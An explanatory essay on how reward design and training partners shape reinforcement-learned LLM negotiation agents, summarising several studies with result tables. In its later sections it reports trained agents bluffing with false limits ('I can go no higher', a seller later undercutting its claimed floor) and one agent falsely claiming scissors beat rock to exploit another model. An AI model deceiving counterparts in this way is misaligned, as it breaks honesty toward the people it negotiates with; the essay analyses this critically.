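Against a selfish agent, the joint-utility agent earned 10 points less than another selfish agent would have. Against a joint-utility agent, a selfish agent earned only slightly more than a joint-utility agent would have (50.6 compared with 49.9). A developer choosing between these two rewards would therefore pick the selfish reward mainly to protect against selfish opponents. If every developer does so, each agent earns 27.5 points.

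Cao and colleagues found something similar when they trained a selfish agent in a community of ten that included prosocial agents. When agents could see each other's offers, the selfish agent took 76% to 88% of the points it could get from the prosocial ones. When name tags let it recognise individual agents, it took 95% to 100%.

An agent that bargains for a principal also has a duty to that principal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* warns that friendly, helpful models may volunteer private information and give way at the first sign of resistance. A joint-utility reward could reinforce both behaviors. Other developers are also training tougher counterparts. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that captured more than double the surplus of much larger models.

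One response is to make generosity conditional. The reciprocal agents in the table learned through Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the usual update. The term makes actions that help the other side more probable if the agent has been doing well recently, and less probable if it has been doing badly. The resulting agents mostly cooperate with cooperators and stop cooperating when the other side gets greedy.

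With this protection, the reciprocal agent scored only 1.3 points less than a selfish agent would have against a selfish counterpart, and 11.6 points more against a reciprocal one. If every counterpart is either selfish or reciprocal, the reciprocal agent scores higher on average once more than about one in ten are reciprocal.

The reciprocal agent also held up against an agent trained specifically to beat it. The reciprocal agent was frozen during this training, and its opponent learned to cooperate because that earned the most reward. The same training against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced an agent that exploited that model, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

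But the method isn't fully reliable, since two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. It also depends on repeated rounds and on revealing both sides' hands and requests after each one. Someone selling a single car has no next round to retaliate in and usually doesn't learn what the buyer would have paid.

Another reply is to limit generosity within the reward, as Shea and Yu did by penalising their seller for accepting less than an even share. They tested it against simulated buyers who insisted on keeping between 50% and 80% of the surplus, and the average fairness score stayed between −0.09 and −0.15. But these buyers were less stubborn than those percentages suggest, because they recalculated the surplus after each concession. A buyer who kept 80% each time would have given up nearly half of the original amount after three concessions. A buyer who made no concessions could wait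 for the seller's final offer of $12,600 and take $900 of the $1,000 surplus.

People may also exploit generous agents less than trained agents do. In the contract experiment, the agent trained with a prosocial partner scored 0.44 to the most selfish agent's 0.75. With people, who had an incentive to outscore it, it trailed by only 0.58 to 0.62. The prosocial agent trained with a selfish partner did slightly better against the most selfish agent, at 0.50 to 0.70, and tied with people at 0.57. It had the highest agreement rate of the five, so training with a selfish partner doesn't seem to have made it harder to reach a deal with.

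## Can a self-interested agent learn to compromise from its training partner?

An agent rewarded only for its own points can learn to compromise if its training partner refuses to give in. Chawla and colleagues kept the own-utility reward but replaced the imitation partner with a stubborn one. Walkaways in negotiations with people fell from 19.8% to 9.7%, but the agent's own score didn't rise significantly. Newer experiments with large language models also suggest that the partner matters, but they didn't include human negotiators.

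### A partner that says yes too easily

Chawla and colleagues blame the failures of the 2017 agents on the simulated partner. About 80% of the human dialogues in DealOrNoDeal end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree however bad the deal is. In one example, the pile holds two books, a hat and three balls. To the partner, the hat is worth 7 points, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The learner asks for the hat and all the balls, and the partner replies "deal". The learner scores 8 points, while the partner is left with the two books and scores 0.

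The 80% figure can't be the whole explanation, because a partner that refused one demand in five would teach restraint quite well if it refused the worst ones. The imitation model's answers also depend too little on what it stands to lose. People in the recordings probably agreed mostly to offers they found acceptable, and the model learned to agree without learning to judge the offers.

### Two rewards and three partners

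To separate the partner's effect from the reward's, Chawla and colleagues trained six agents. Three received their own points as the reward ("selfish"), and three received the Fehr-Schmidt reward with both weights at 0.75 ("fair"). They first trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitation model. They then froze those two agents and used each as the partner for a new selfish agent and a new fair one. Each agent trained for nearly 16,000 dialogues. If a dialogue reached 20 utterances, it ended and both sides got 0.

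Because of this limit, an agent can learn to compromise from a selfish partner. The partner never leaves and keeps asking for the items it wants. A learner that does the same runs out of time and scores 0, while one that gives up the hat may still keep items worth 6. Training therefore favors giving way, even though the learner's reward doesn't include the partner's score.

Each agent then had about 100 conversations with people, none of whom took part twice. Participants received $2 and a chance to win $10. Better performance and more effort raised that chance, so participants had a weak reason to prefer 7 points to 6.

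| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Walkaways | Agent's points per deal | Person's points per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 6.96 | 5.86 |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 6.88 | 6.07 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 6.54 | 6.85 |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 6.32 | 6.03 |
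| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 6.43 | 6.24 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 6.12 | 5.89 |

The training partner made a significant difference to walkaways among the selfish agents but not among the fair ones. The selfish agent that practised with a fair partner did worst, which makes sense because a fair partner also gives way. It lost 22 of 90 negotiations to walkaways, against 19 of 96 for the selfish agent trained with the imitation model, so the gap could easily be chance. On this task, then, the choice of partner matters a great deal to a developer using the own-utility reward and very little to one using the fair reward.

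The selfish agent trained with the imitation model is essentially the 2017 agent, yet it reached a deal with people about 80% of the time, compared with 67% in 2017. Much of the difference may come from how the two teams counted deals. In about 30% of cases, the final split entered by the person didn't match the one entered by the agent. Chawla and colleagues read these dialogues, found that most of the mismatches were mistakes by one side, and filled in the deal the two had reached. In 2017 such mismatches counted as failures, so some of those failures were probably mistakes in entering the split rather than refusals to agree.

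### Was the selfish agent with a selfish partner the best?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that it was, and compare the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people pursuing their own interest end up serving others. The agent had the highest joint score of the six, 12.09. But the fair agent with a fair partner scored 11.91, and each figure has a standard error of more than 0.4, so the two scores are statistically indistinguishable.

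The agent's own points, which it was trained to maximise, don't support the conclusion either. None of the differences between the six agents were significant, and two of the fair agents scored slightly more for themselves than any selfish agent did. Replacing the imitation partner with a selfish one raised the selfish agent's own average by 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, but raised the person's average by 1.5, which is much too large to be chance.

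The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that this agent found better trades when it reached a deal. Its deals were worth a combined 13.4 points to the two sides, compared with 12.0 to 12.7 for the fair agents. The fair agents seem to have settled too quickly, in conversations that averaged under five utterances. In one of them, a person offered the agent two balls and a book and asked for the hat and the other two books. The agent said "deal" and scored 4 to the person's 8. Each book was worth 2 points to the agent and nothing to the person, so asking for the other two would have given both sides 8.

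The selfish agent was more inclined to keep asking. In one dialogue that Chawla and colleagues highlight, the person cared only about the book. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then proposed taking the ball and two of the three hats. It got 7 points and the person got the full 10. The deal still wasted some value, because the third hat went to the person, who had no use for it.

In another published dialogue, the same agent was much less cooperative. The person offered all four hats, which would have given the agent 8 points and the person 10. The agent held out for a ball as well and got it. The ball was worth 1 point to the agent and 3 to the person, so the joint score fell from 18 to 16. An agent trained this way concedes when it expects refusal to lower its own score, and it has no reason to concede just to spare the other side a loss.

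People rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, and gave the fair agents significantly higher ratings on both. Among the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner received the highest ratings, close to those of the fair agents. Chawla and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to the extra points people won from fair agents, but people won even more points from this selfish agent and didn't rate it any higher than the fair ones. A quick, easy negotiation may have mattered as much to them as the result.

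The training partner had a much smaller effect in an earlier experiment, the contract game of Sunder and colleagues. Selfish agents there reached agreement with people about equally often whether they had trained with a selfish or a prosocial partner. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy, but the evidence for the large effect in DealOrNoDeal is a single study, in which the difference was between 19 walkaways and 10.

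### When the agents met each other

Chawla and colleagues also had every pair of agents negotiate 388 times. The two selfish agents that had trained with easy partners exploited the fair agents. When they negotiated with agents like themselves, they deadlocked and both sides scored extremely low.

Greed alone doesn't explain one deadlock between two copies of the standard selfish agent. The pile held a book, two hats and two balls. The first agent valued the hats most and the second the balls, so giving the first agent the hats and the second everything else would have earned them 6 and 8 points. They argued until the turn limit and got nothing. In the last message, the second agent asked only for the book, which would have left the first with 8 points, but it was too late to accept.

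The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner did well in nearly all of these pairings, and so did its counterparts. It still asks for a lot, which works against a partner that yields, but it concedes before time runs out, which helps when the partner holds firm.

### A buyer that learned when to concede

Large language models make it possible to start with a firmer partner. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the learner is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that plays the buyer, and the partner is a frozen copy that plays the seller. They haggle for up to six rounds over one product from a set of Amazon price records. Each side has a private limit. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

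R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. This is an own-utility reward expressed as a share of the surplus. A buyer who pays the seller's cost gets 1, and one who spends the whole budget gets 0. Ending without a deal also gives 0. If the budget is below the cost, every possible deal gives a negative reward, so the buyer does best to leave. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

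The program running the negotiations also blocks any sale below cost, so a buyer cannot push this seller below that limit by insisting. The 2017 partner, by contrast, could eventually be pushed into accepting a deal that gave it nothing.

Over 60 rounds of training, each with 512 negotiations, the buyer's behaviour changed in four phases:

- Greed (rounds 0 to 12). The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned that lower opening offers led to lower prices.
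- Deadlock (rounds 12 to 20). Its offers became so low that the seller kept refusing. Conversations grew longer, the deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the reward stopped rising because a few excellent deals offset many zeros.
- Concession (rounds 20 to 30). The buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered.
- Persuasion (rounds 30 to 60). Opening offers fell again, but this time the buyer kept closing about 90% of its negotiations, over longer conversations.

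The second and third phases are good evidence for Chawla and colleagues' diagnosis. The reward still counted only the buyer's own gain, but the buyer moderated its demands because the partner rejected excessive ones.

### Did the lesson carry over to other sellers?

The researchers tested the trained buyer on 128 new products, first with the Qwen3 seller from its training and then with GPT-5.4, which it had not trained with. They did not test it with human sellers.

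| Buyer | Seller | Reward | Deals | Buyer's share of the surplus per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.01 | 73% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.44 |
| Trained Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.77 | 92% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 91% | 0.20 (calculated) |
| Trained Qwen3 | GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.54 (calculated) |

The last two shares differ from the published ones. The paper defines the buyer's share as an average over successful deals, and its figures for the Qwen3 seller fit that definition. GPT-5.4, for example, closed 91.8% of its negotiations at an average share of 0.438, and the product of the two is its reward, 0.402. For the GPT-5.4 seller, however, the paper gives the trained buyer a reward of 0.408, a deal rate of 75% and a share of 0.408. These can't all be right if the share covers only deals. The share there seems to count failed negotiations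 as 0, so dividing it by the deal rate gives the average over successful deals, about 0.54.

Against the unfamiliar seller, the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Something similar but much more severe happened to the 2017 agents when they moved from the simulator to people. The trained buyer still earned more than twice GPT-5.4's reward, so the lost deals were worth it by its own objective.

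The seller lost more than the buyer gained. Counting failures as 0, the seller kept an average of about 0.73 of the surplus with GPT-5.4 as the buyer and about 0.34 with the trained buyer. The seller lost 0.39 and the buyer gained 0.23, and nobody received the remaining 0.16 because the negotiations failed. A company that deploys such a buyer might be pleased with it, but someone responsible for a whole marketplace should be less pleased.

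The trained buyer was also good at getting stubborn opponents to agree. When the researchers told the Qwen3 seller to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer closed 40% of its negotiations, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Persuasion or bluffing?

A pair of transcripts shows how training changes the buyer's style. The product is a cologne that cost the seller $23.24 and is listed at $70, and the buyer's budget is $56. The untrained buyer offers $50, then says that $56 is its maximum and pays it. The trained buyer opens at $10, moves to $25, and then offers $30, adding "I can go no higher." The seller accepts, and the buyer's reward is (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or about 0.79.

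The buyer could have gone $26 higher, so its statement was false. The 2017 agents' demands for worthless items were also misleading, but they were offers, not false statements. The reward depends only on the price, so it gives the buyer no reason to avoid lying, and the buyer risks little by making a claim that can't be checked. The seller also bluffed, saying it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was less than $24.

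That exchange also casts some doubt on the name of the fourth phase. The seller had mentioned $30 in its first reply, so the buyer may have needed little persuasion to get there. The buyer may mostly have learned how far this seller tends to lower its price and how long that takes. It does get the seller to accept low offers, but we don't know whether its wording helps. Replaying the same sequence of prices with neutral wording would show whether the seller still accepts.

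### A seller trained against trained buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three frozen copies of the finished buyer as training partners for a seller. Much as in Chawla and colleagues' experiment, the seller practised with opponents that reinforcement learning had already made self-interested.

The seller can send at most seven messages, with no more than three to any one buyer. The buyers can't see each other's conversations. One has a budget of 40 to 55% of the list price, another 65 to 80% and the third 100 to 115%, in random order. All three open with similar low offers so that the seller can't tell them apart at first. The reward is the seller's profit as a share of the profit at the list price, capped at 1. It is 0 if there is no sale and −1 if the seller breaks a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost.

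This seller learned in a different order from the buyer. During the first 12 training steps, it stopped selling below cost. Until about step 30, it learned to close more deals, at prices barely above cost. It then started to hold out for higher prices, and by step 72 it was getting 68% of the available profit per deal. It never went through a phase of making greedy demands that led to deadlock. Opponents that open low and concede slowly probably made such demands unprofitable early in training, so the seller had to learn to close deals before it could learn to hold out for better prices.

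On new products, the trained seller closed 83% of its negotiations and earned a reward of 0.58, while GPT-5.1 closed 68% and earned 0.12. The trained seller made 99.5% of its sales to the buyer with the largest budget.

Liu and colleagues then changed the market so that the seller faced five buyers, whose budgets followed no fixed pattern and who could open with any offer. The trained seller still had the highest reward, at 0.54 to GPT-5.1's 0.40, but it closed only 71% of its negotiations, while GPT-5.1 closed 95%. The researchers describe this as strategic selectivity. Some selectivity is reasonable when a seller can lose one buyer and still sell to another, but in the failed negotiations it sold to none of the five and got a reward of 0.

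It is also a weaker test of generality than it sounds, because the varied buyers were three snapshots from a single training run and probably bargained in fairly similar ways. Like the buyer before it, the seller relied on false limits. In one transcript it says it can't go below the list price of $34.99, but it later sells for $32.50.

### Repairing the partner where it is weak

Kwon and colleagues repair the imitation partner instead of replacing it, by teaching it how to answer the learner's unusual moves.

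After a round of practice, the partner model calculates the probability of each of the learner's moves. The researchers pick the 500 negotiations with the least probable moves and ask an expert to take over the partner's side in them. They add the expert's replies to the training data, retrain the partner, and let the learner continue. If the learner has started to repeat an unfair proposal, for example, the expert refuses it or ends the conversation, the partner learns to do the same, and the proposal stops earning points.

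The expert is meant to be a person, who needs no training in negotiation. Kwon and colleagues estimate that 50 people could supply 500 responses in about ten minutes. In their experiments, however, the expert was another model trained on all of the human dialogues, while the learner and its partner started from a deliberately poor, less varied selection. The agents also exchanged structured moves such as "propose" and "insist" rather than ordinary sentences.

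People took part only in the final evaluation, in which 101 of them negotiated with the trained agents. The new agent scored better relative to the other side than one trained with alternating rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. It also reached more agreements, and more Pareto-optimal ones, than an agent trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed partner. People said they would be happy to have it represent them. Human negotiators still outscored every agent, including the expert, which suggests that people bargain harder than the recorded dialogues imply. If so, the partner might learn more from real people's replies than it did from the simulated expert.

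Kwon and colleagues also tried changing the reward, adding a bonus for Pareto-optimal deals to the agent's own points. The agreement rate rose, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell. They suspect that an all-or-nothing bonus gives the learner too little guidance, and acknowledge that a more carefully tuned reward might work.

When they started from better data, their method of sending the most surprising negotiations to the expert worked less well than sending random ones. A surprising move is informative when the partner is poorly trained, but may just be a bad move when the partner is already well trained.

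### Why not train against many partners?

The natural next step is to train the agent against a wide range of partners so that it can't specialise in one. Bergemann and colleagues suggest using several models, or earlier versions of the learner. Chawla and colleagues thought variety would probably be best for an agent rewarded only for its own score, but training became unstable when they tried it.

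Learning to compromise is difficult partly because the best demand depends on the partner, and an agent can learn little about its partner from a short conversation. In the invented example from earlier, the simulator accepts a demand for 9 points almost as readily as one for 6, while people usually refuse 9 and accept 6. Suppose half of the training partners respond like the simulator and half like people. An agent that could tell them apart would average 6.75 points by demanding 9 from the first group and 6 from the second. An agent that can't tell them apart averages 5.85 by always demanding 9 and 5.55 by always demanding 6. It will learn to demand 9 from everyone, including people, as long as more than 43% of its partners respond like the simulator, so adding a few partners who respond like people isn't enough.

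Varying the partner also makes the reward noisier. If the learner says the same thing in two attempts at a scenario and meets a generous partner in one and a stubborn partner in the other, GRPO will reinforce its words in the first attempt and discourage them in the second. The noise averages out over many attempts, but it slows learning. Using the same partner for every attempt at a scenario should reduce it.

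*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed pool of training partners on a simulated sales task, in which a model phones customers about cars and asks to stay in touch on the messaging app WeChat. An agent trained with three different language models as customers had a success rate of 64.2%, barely above the 62.8% it started with. An agent trained with only one of the three, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 84.6%. This shows that training with several partners can work less well than training with one good one. It doesn't prove that variety itself was harmful, because the other two models may simply have been worse customers to practise on.

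Training can also become unstable when the partner learns at the same time. If one side gets tougher, the other learns to give way, which rewards the toughness. If both get tougher, every attempt earns a reward of 0 and GRPO has no signal to learn from. Wang and colleagues reward each model only for its own results and stabilise training in two ways. Each model sometimes plays against an older version of the other, so that it stays able to handle earlier behaviour, and the two models update at different rates.

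They compared this approach with fixed partners on DealOrNoDeal, using 9-billion-parameter Qwen models. The last column shows the agent's utility, as a share of the maximum, when negotiating with GLM-5.2, a model that none of the agents had trained with. Failures count as 0. The figure is calculated from their agreement rates and average utility over agreed deals.

| Training partner | Agreement with training partner | Agreement with GLM-5.2 | Agreement with a copy of itself | Own utility with GLM-5.2 |
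|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen, same size | 89.7% | 79.4% | 56.3% | 0.29 |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% | 0.52 |
| Learning partner, first agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 71.9% | 0.56 |
| Learning partner, second agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 70.6% | 0.63 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing a strong partner. Replacing the Qwen partner with a fixed DeepSeek partner nearly doubled the agent's utility with GLM-5.2, and letting the partner learn added a smaller amount. All of these agents were rewarded only for their own points, so the partner alone accounts for the differences.

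The deadlock that Chawla and colleagues saw between selfish agents also returned. Each of the two agents trained with a fixed partner failed to agree with a copy of itself about half the time. The agents that had learned together did better, but their agreement rate also fell, from 97% with each other to about 71% with their own copies. This may be partly because they had settled into unequal roles. In their deals with each other, one averaged 0.81 of its maximum and the other 0.56. Each had learned to reach deals with that particular partner, and a copy of itself bargains differently.

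Even a good range of training partners may leave out something important about the setting. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which software agents exchange price offers without conversation. For an agent trained only in isolated negotiations, the share of rounds in which it found a customer fell from 62% to 16% when customers were scarce and rival carriers competed for them. A second agent, trained alongside rivals, stayed above 91% in every market but often earned less than its competitors. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between the agent's inputs in training and in the tournament, so the experiment does not show how well training with rivals would work without that error.

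## How should a reward treat a failed or a long negotiation?

The lower the no-deal payoff, the surer an agent should be before it holds out for a better deal. Suppose the agent can concede and get 4 points for certain, or hold out for 8 points, which the counterpart will accept with probability p. If holding out fails, the agent gets the no-deal payoff d. Holding out has the higher expected reward when

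8p + (1 − p)d > 4, or p > (4 − d)/(8 − d)

| No-deal payoff | Agent should hold out if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 56% |
| −4 | 67% |
| −20 | 86% |

The deals are worth the same in every row, so a developer can make an agent much bolder or more timid without changing how it ranks the possible deals.

An agreement bonus has the same effect as a penalty for failure. Adding 4 points to every deal makes the two options worth 8 and 12, with no deal still at 0. The threshold is then 8/12, or 67%, the same as with a penalty of 4. The two schemes also produce the same training updates on average, because REINFORCE and GRPO both subtract an average reward.

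The natural choice for d, the reward for a failed negotiation, is what the principal would actually get without the deal. If that is 0 and the agent can either concede for 4 points or hold out for a 60% chance of 8, holding out is better for the principal because it averages 4.8 points. But if the developer trains with d = −4, the expected reward for holding out falls to 3.2, so the agent will concede. If the developer sets d too high, the agent loses deals that its principal would have wanted.

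Developers can also encourage agreement through the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave their DealOrNoDeal agents a reward of 0 for failing to agree, but told them that a moderate score was better than no deal. They instructed the agents to give up only after repeated attempts had failed, or if the other side's demands left them with almost nothing. The prompt may therefore have contributed to the agents' high agreement rates, along with the reward and the training partner.

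### When a walkaway and a bad deal earn the same

Bergemann and colleagues trained buyers and sellers with a reward that has four parts:

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

- Parsing is the share of the agent's messages that contain a correctly formatted command. The agents make and answer offers through short pieces of code.
- Execution is the share of those commands that run successfully.
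- Consistency starts at 1. The agent loses half a point for accepting a worse deal than one it rejected earlier, and half for proposing terms worse than ones already rejected.
- Utility is the agent's share of the surplus if there is a deal, and 0 otherwise.

A deal beyond the agent's own reservation price also gets 0 for utility. Suppose a seller can't go below $100 and the buyer can't go above $90. The seller can earn 1.5, all of it from the first three parts of the reward, whether it walks away or sells for $88. In the paper's formal description of the game, however, that sale has a utility of minus infinity.

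At each stage of training, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1, their training partner, and o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. Each percentage below for deals or loss-making sales comes from 400 negotiations.

| Measure | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller, deals where a profitable one exists | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
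| 14B seller, deals where a profitable one exists | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B buyer, share of surplus per deal | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer, share of surplus per deal | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 8B seller, deals where no profitable one exists | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller, deals where no profitable one exists | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

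Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus in most cases, and reinforcement learning then returned it to about its starting level. Deal rates fell after imitation and rose after reinforcement learning in six of the eight combinations of model size, role and opponent. The exception was the 8B buyer, whose deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8% after imitation, probably because the untrained model bargained too poorly to close many deals.

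Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for the model closing bad deals. Only a closed deal can earn reward for utility, so reinforcement learning teaches the model to close. A loss-making deal earns no less than a walkaway, so the model has no incentive to walk away when every available deal is bad.

This fits the 14B seller well. After imitation, it closed about half of its negotiations with GPT-4.1. Trained sellers at that stage averaged at most 68% of the surplus per deal in any price range, so this one averaged no more than 34% over all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it closed nearly all of them with a 40.2% share, for an overall average of about 40%. Conceding more therefore increased the reward, and would also benefit any seller with no other buyer. The more selective imitation-trained version would be better only if the seller's alternative to a deal were worth at least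 13% of the surplus.

A no-deal payoff of 0 can't explain the 8B buyer's results, because its average utility, which was part of its reward, fell after reinforcement learning. Over all negotiations with GPT-4.1, the buyer averaged 0.698 × 0.408, or about 0.28, after imitation. After reinforcement learning, it would have averaged only 0.20 even if it had closed every deal.

The other three parts of the reward may be responsible, since together they are worth up to 1.5 points, while utility is worth at most 1. A buyer that accepts the first offer has rejected nothing, so it can't fail the consistency test, and it sends fewer messages in which it could make a coding error.

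The training software may have accidentally penalized long talks. If a conversation exceeded about 16,000 tokens, the software ended it and set the whole reward to 0, and a ten-round negotiation could come close to this limit. The researchers made sure these conversations had little direct effect on the model. But if the zeros still counted in GRPO's group average, they made shorter attempts at the same scenario look better. Retraining the buyer with each part of the reward removed in turn would show which of these explanations is right.

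Loss-making sales are a separate problem, which the reward failed to correct in the 8B seller. In 400 negotiations with GPT-4.1, that seller made 16 such sales before training, 2 after imitation and 16 after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, it made 16, 1 and 26. The 14B seller, trained with the same reward, never made more than one in 400, so the reward alone doesn't seem to have caused the mistake. If one attempt at a scenario ends in a loss-making sale and another in a sensible walkaway, both receive the same utility, so GRPO can't use utility to favor the walkaway.

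Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalizing deals beyond the reservation price, but they haven't tested this. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and the seller trained by Liu and colleagues already lose reward for such prices. Any negative reward for such a deal makes walking away the better choice, because an agent knows its own limit and doesn't have to weigh probabilities. Penalizing a failure to agree without also penalizing such deals would make things worse. If failing to agree earned −0.3 and a loss-making sale still earned 0, the seller would do best to sell at a loss whenever it couldn't sell at a profit.

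### Do tougher negotiators close fewer deals?

Bergemann and colleagues also held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five general-purpose models from 2025, without training them to bargain. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself. These are the results for the 400 items in each pairing that had a price acceptable to both sides:

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deals as seller |
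|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.3% (calculated) | 49.6% | 92.1% (calculated) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and closed the most deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, faster than any other seller. The 2017 agents also made high demands but tended to repeat them.

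Conceding quickly doesn't guarantee a deal. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest, giving up 67% of its remaining margin each round, and closed the fewest deals. It may have reached its limit and left while the seller still had room to lower the price.

A skilled negotiator can therefore beat a weaker one on both share and deal rate, but a given model may still lose deals if it becomes tougher. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller, at 43% per round, and had the second-highest share but the lowest deal rate. The 14B seller also lost half of its deals when imitation made it more selective. If the deal rate falls during training, a developer should first check whether the agent has stopped making concessions, since o3's results suggest that the agent's opening demands may not be the problem.

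### What does a seller learn if it can't afford to leave?

Tabacof and Joglekar made failure worse than any contract. Their seller's utility runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and its reward is

r = (utility, or −0.3 without a deal) − 0.05 × (share of its turns with faulty formatting) − 0.05 × max(0, n − 9)/3

where n is the number of rounds, up to 12. With these values, a seller choosing between a certain 0.4 and a possible 0.8 should hold out if its chance is above 64%, compared with 50% if failure earned 0. If the buyer makes a final offer, the seller should accept it however bad it is.

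The researchers trained models of four sizes and tested each in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not negotiated with before, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The score below is the first part of the reward, without the two small penalties. Joint welfare is the sum of both sides' utilities.

| Model size | Score, before → after | Deal rate, before → after | Joint welfare, before → after |
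|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 → 0.424 | 93.9% → 90.9% | 1.162 → 1.177 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 → 0.453 | 99.7% → 99.7% | 1.144 → 1.168 |
| 12B | 0.525 → 0.588 | 100.0% → 99.8% | 1.171 → 1.178 |
| 31B | 0.542 → 0.620 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 1.197 → 1.202 |

The larger models gained more, but this may not be due to size alone. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once, and the two smallest have a different architecture from the others. Tripling the size of the training steps raised the gains of the two smallest models to 0.037 and 0.089, and the 4.5B model then had the largest gain of the four.

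The three larger models reached a deal in almost every negotiation before training, so the penalty for failure had very little to correct, and they improved by getting better terms. After training with the larger steps, the 31B seller named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0%. Its average opening offer would have earned it 0.757 if the buyer had accepted it unchanged, and its final deals earned about 0.135 less. The 12B seller changed in a similar way. Like o3, these sellers asked for a lot and then settled for less. However, their opening offers may not have raised their scores, because the 4.5B seller named terms in its first message in only 20.7% of negotiations.

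A deal rate near 100% doesn't show how much of the sellers' gain came at the buyers' expense. With the standard training steps, the buyers' losses equaled 88% of the 12B seller's gain and 93% of the 31B seller's, and joint welfare didn't rise detectably. With the larger steps, the buyers lost about half of what the sellers gained, and joint welfare rose by 0.035 with the 12B seller and 0.042 with the 31B seller.

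Whether training improved the 2.3B seller depends on how failure is scored. After training, it closed fewer deals, but its utility per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496. If failure scored 0, its average over all negotiations would rise slightly, from 0.44 to 0.45. If failure scored −1, as in He et al., the average would fall from 0.38 to 0.36. The averages before and after training are equal when failure scores about −0.35, which is almost exactly the value the reward used.

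The penalty also didn't stop another 2.3B seller, trained with steps ten times the standard size, from becoming stubborn. It closed only 87.6% of its negotiations, and in the failed ones it repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve turns. It scored 0.112 more than the untrained model against GPT-5.6-Terra, but about the same as the untrained model against Claude Sonnet 5. Its training partners were also GPT models, so it had probably learned that GPT buyers give in.

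A seller trained with this reward can learn to get good terms, but not when to leave. That is fine if the principal would accept every possible contract. Otherwise, a buyer who knows that the seller prefers any contract to failure can wait for better terms. Tabacof and Joglekar's buyers didn't know this, so their experiment doesn't show how much the seller would lose to a buyer who did.

### Paying for another round

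The length penalty in this reward is very small. It doesn't apply in the first nine rounds, and each of the last three reduces the reward by about 0.017. In the eleventh round, a seller with a 40% chance of improving its contract by 0.05 should continue, because the expected gain of 0.02 is larger than the penalty. If the chance is 30%, the expected gain is only 0.015, so the seller should accept the current offer.

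Most negotiations ended long before the length penalty mattered, after five to seven rounds on average. The 31B seller's conversations became about 30% shorter after training with the larger steps, but the penalty is very unlikely to be the reason. After this training, the seller listed most of the contract in its first message, which left less to discuss.

A much larger penalty per round could easily do harm. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer that stopped earliest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 5.7 rounds and got the worst results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.1 rounds and did nearly as well as o3. Five models are too few to show that negotiating for longer caused the better results. But if each round carries a large penalty, an agent will concede to finish sooner, and the counterpart will gain whatever the agent concedes.

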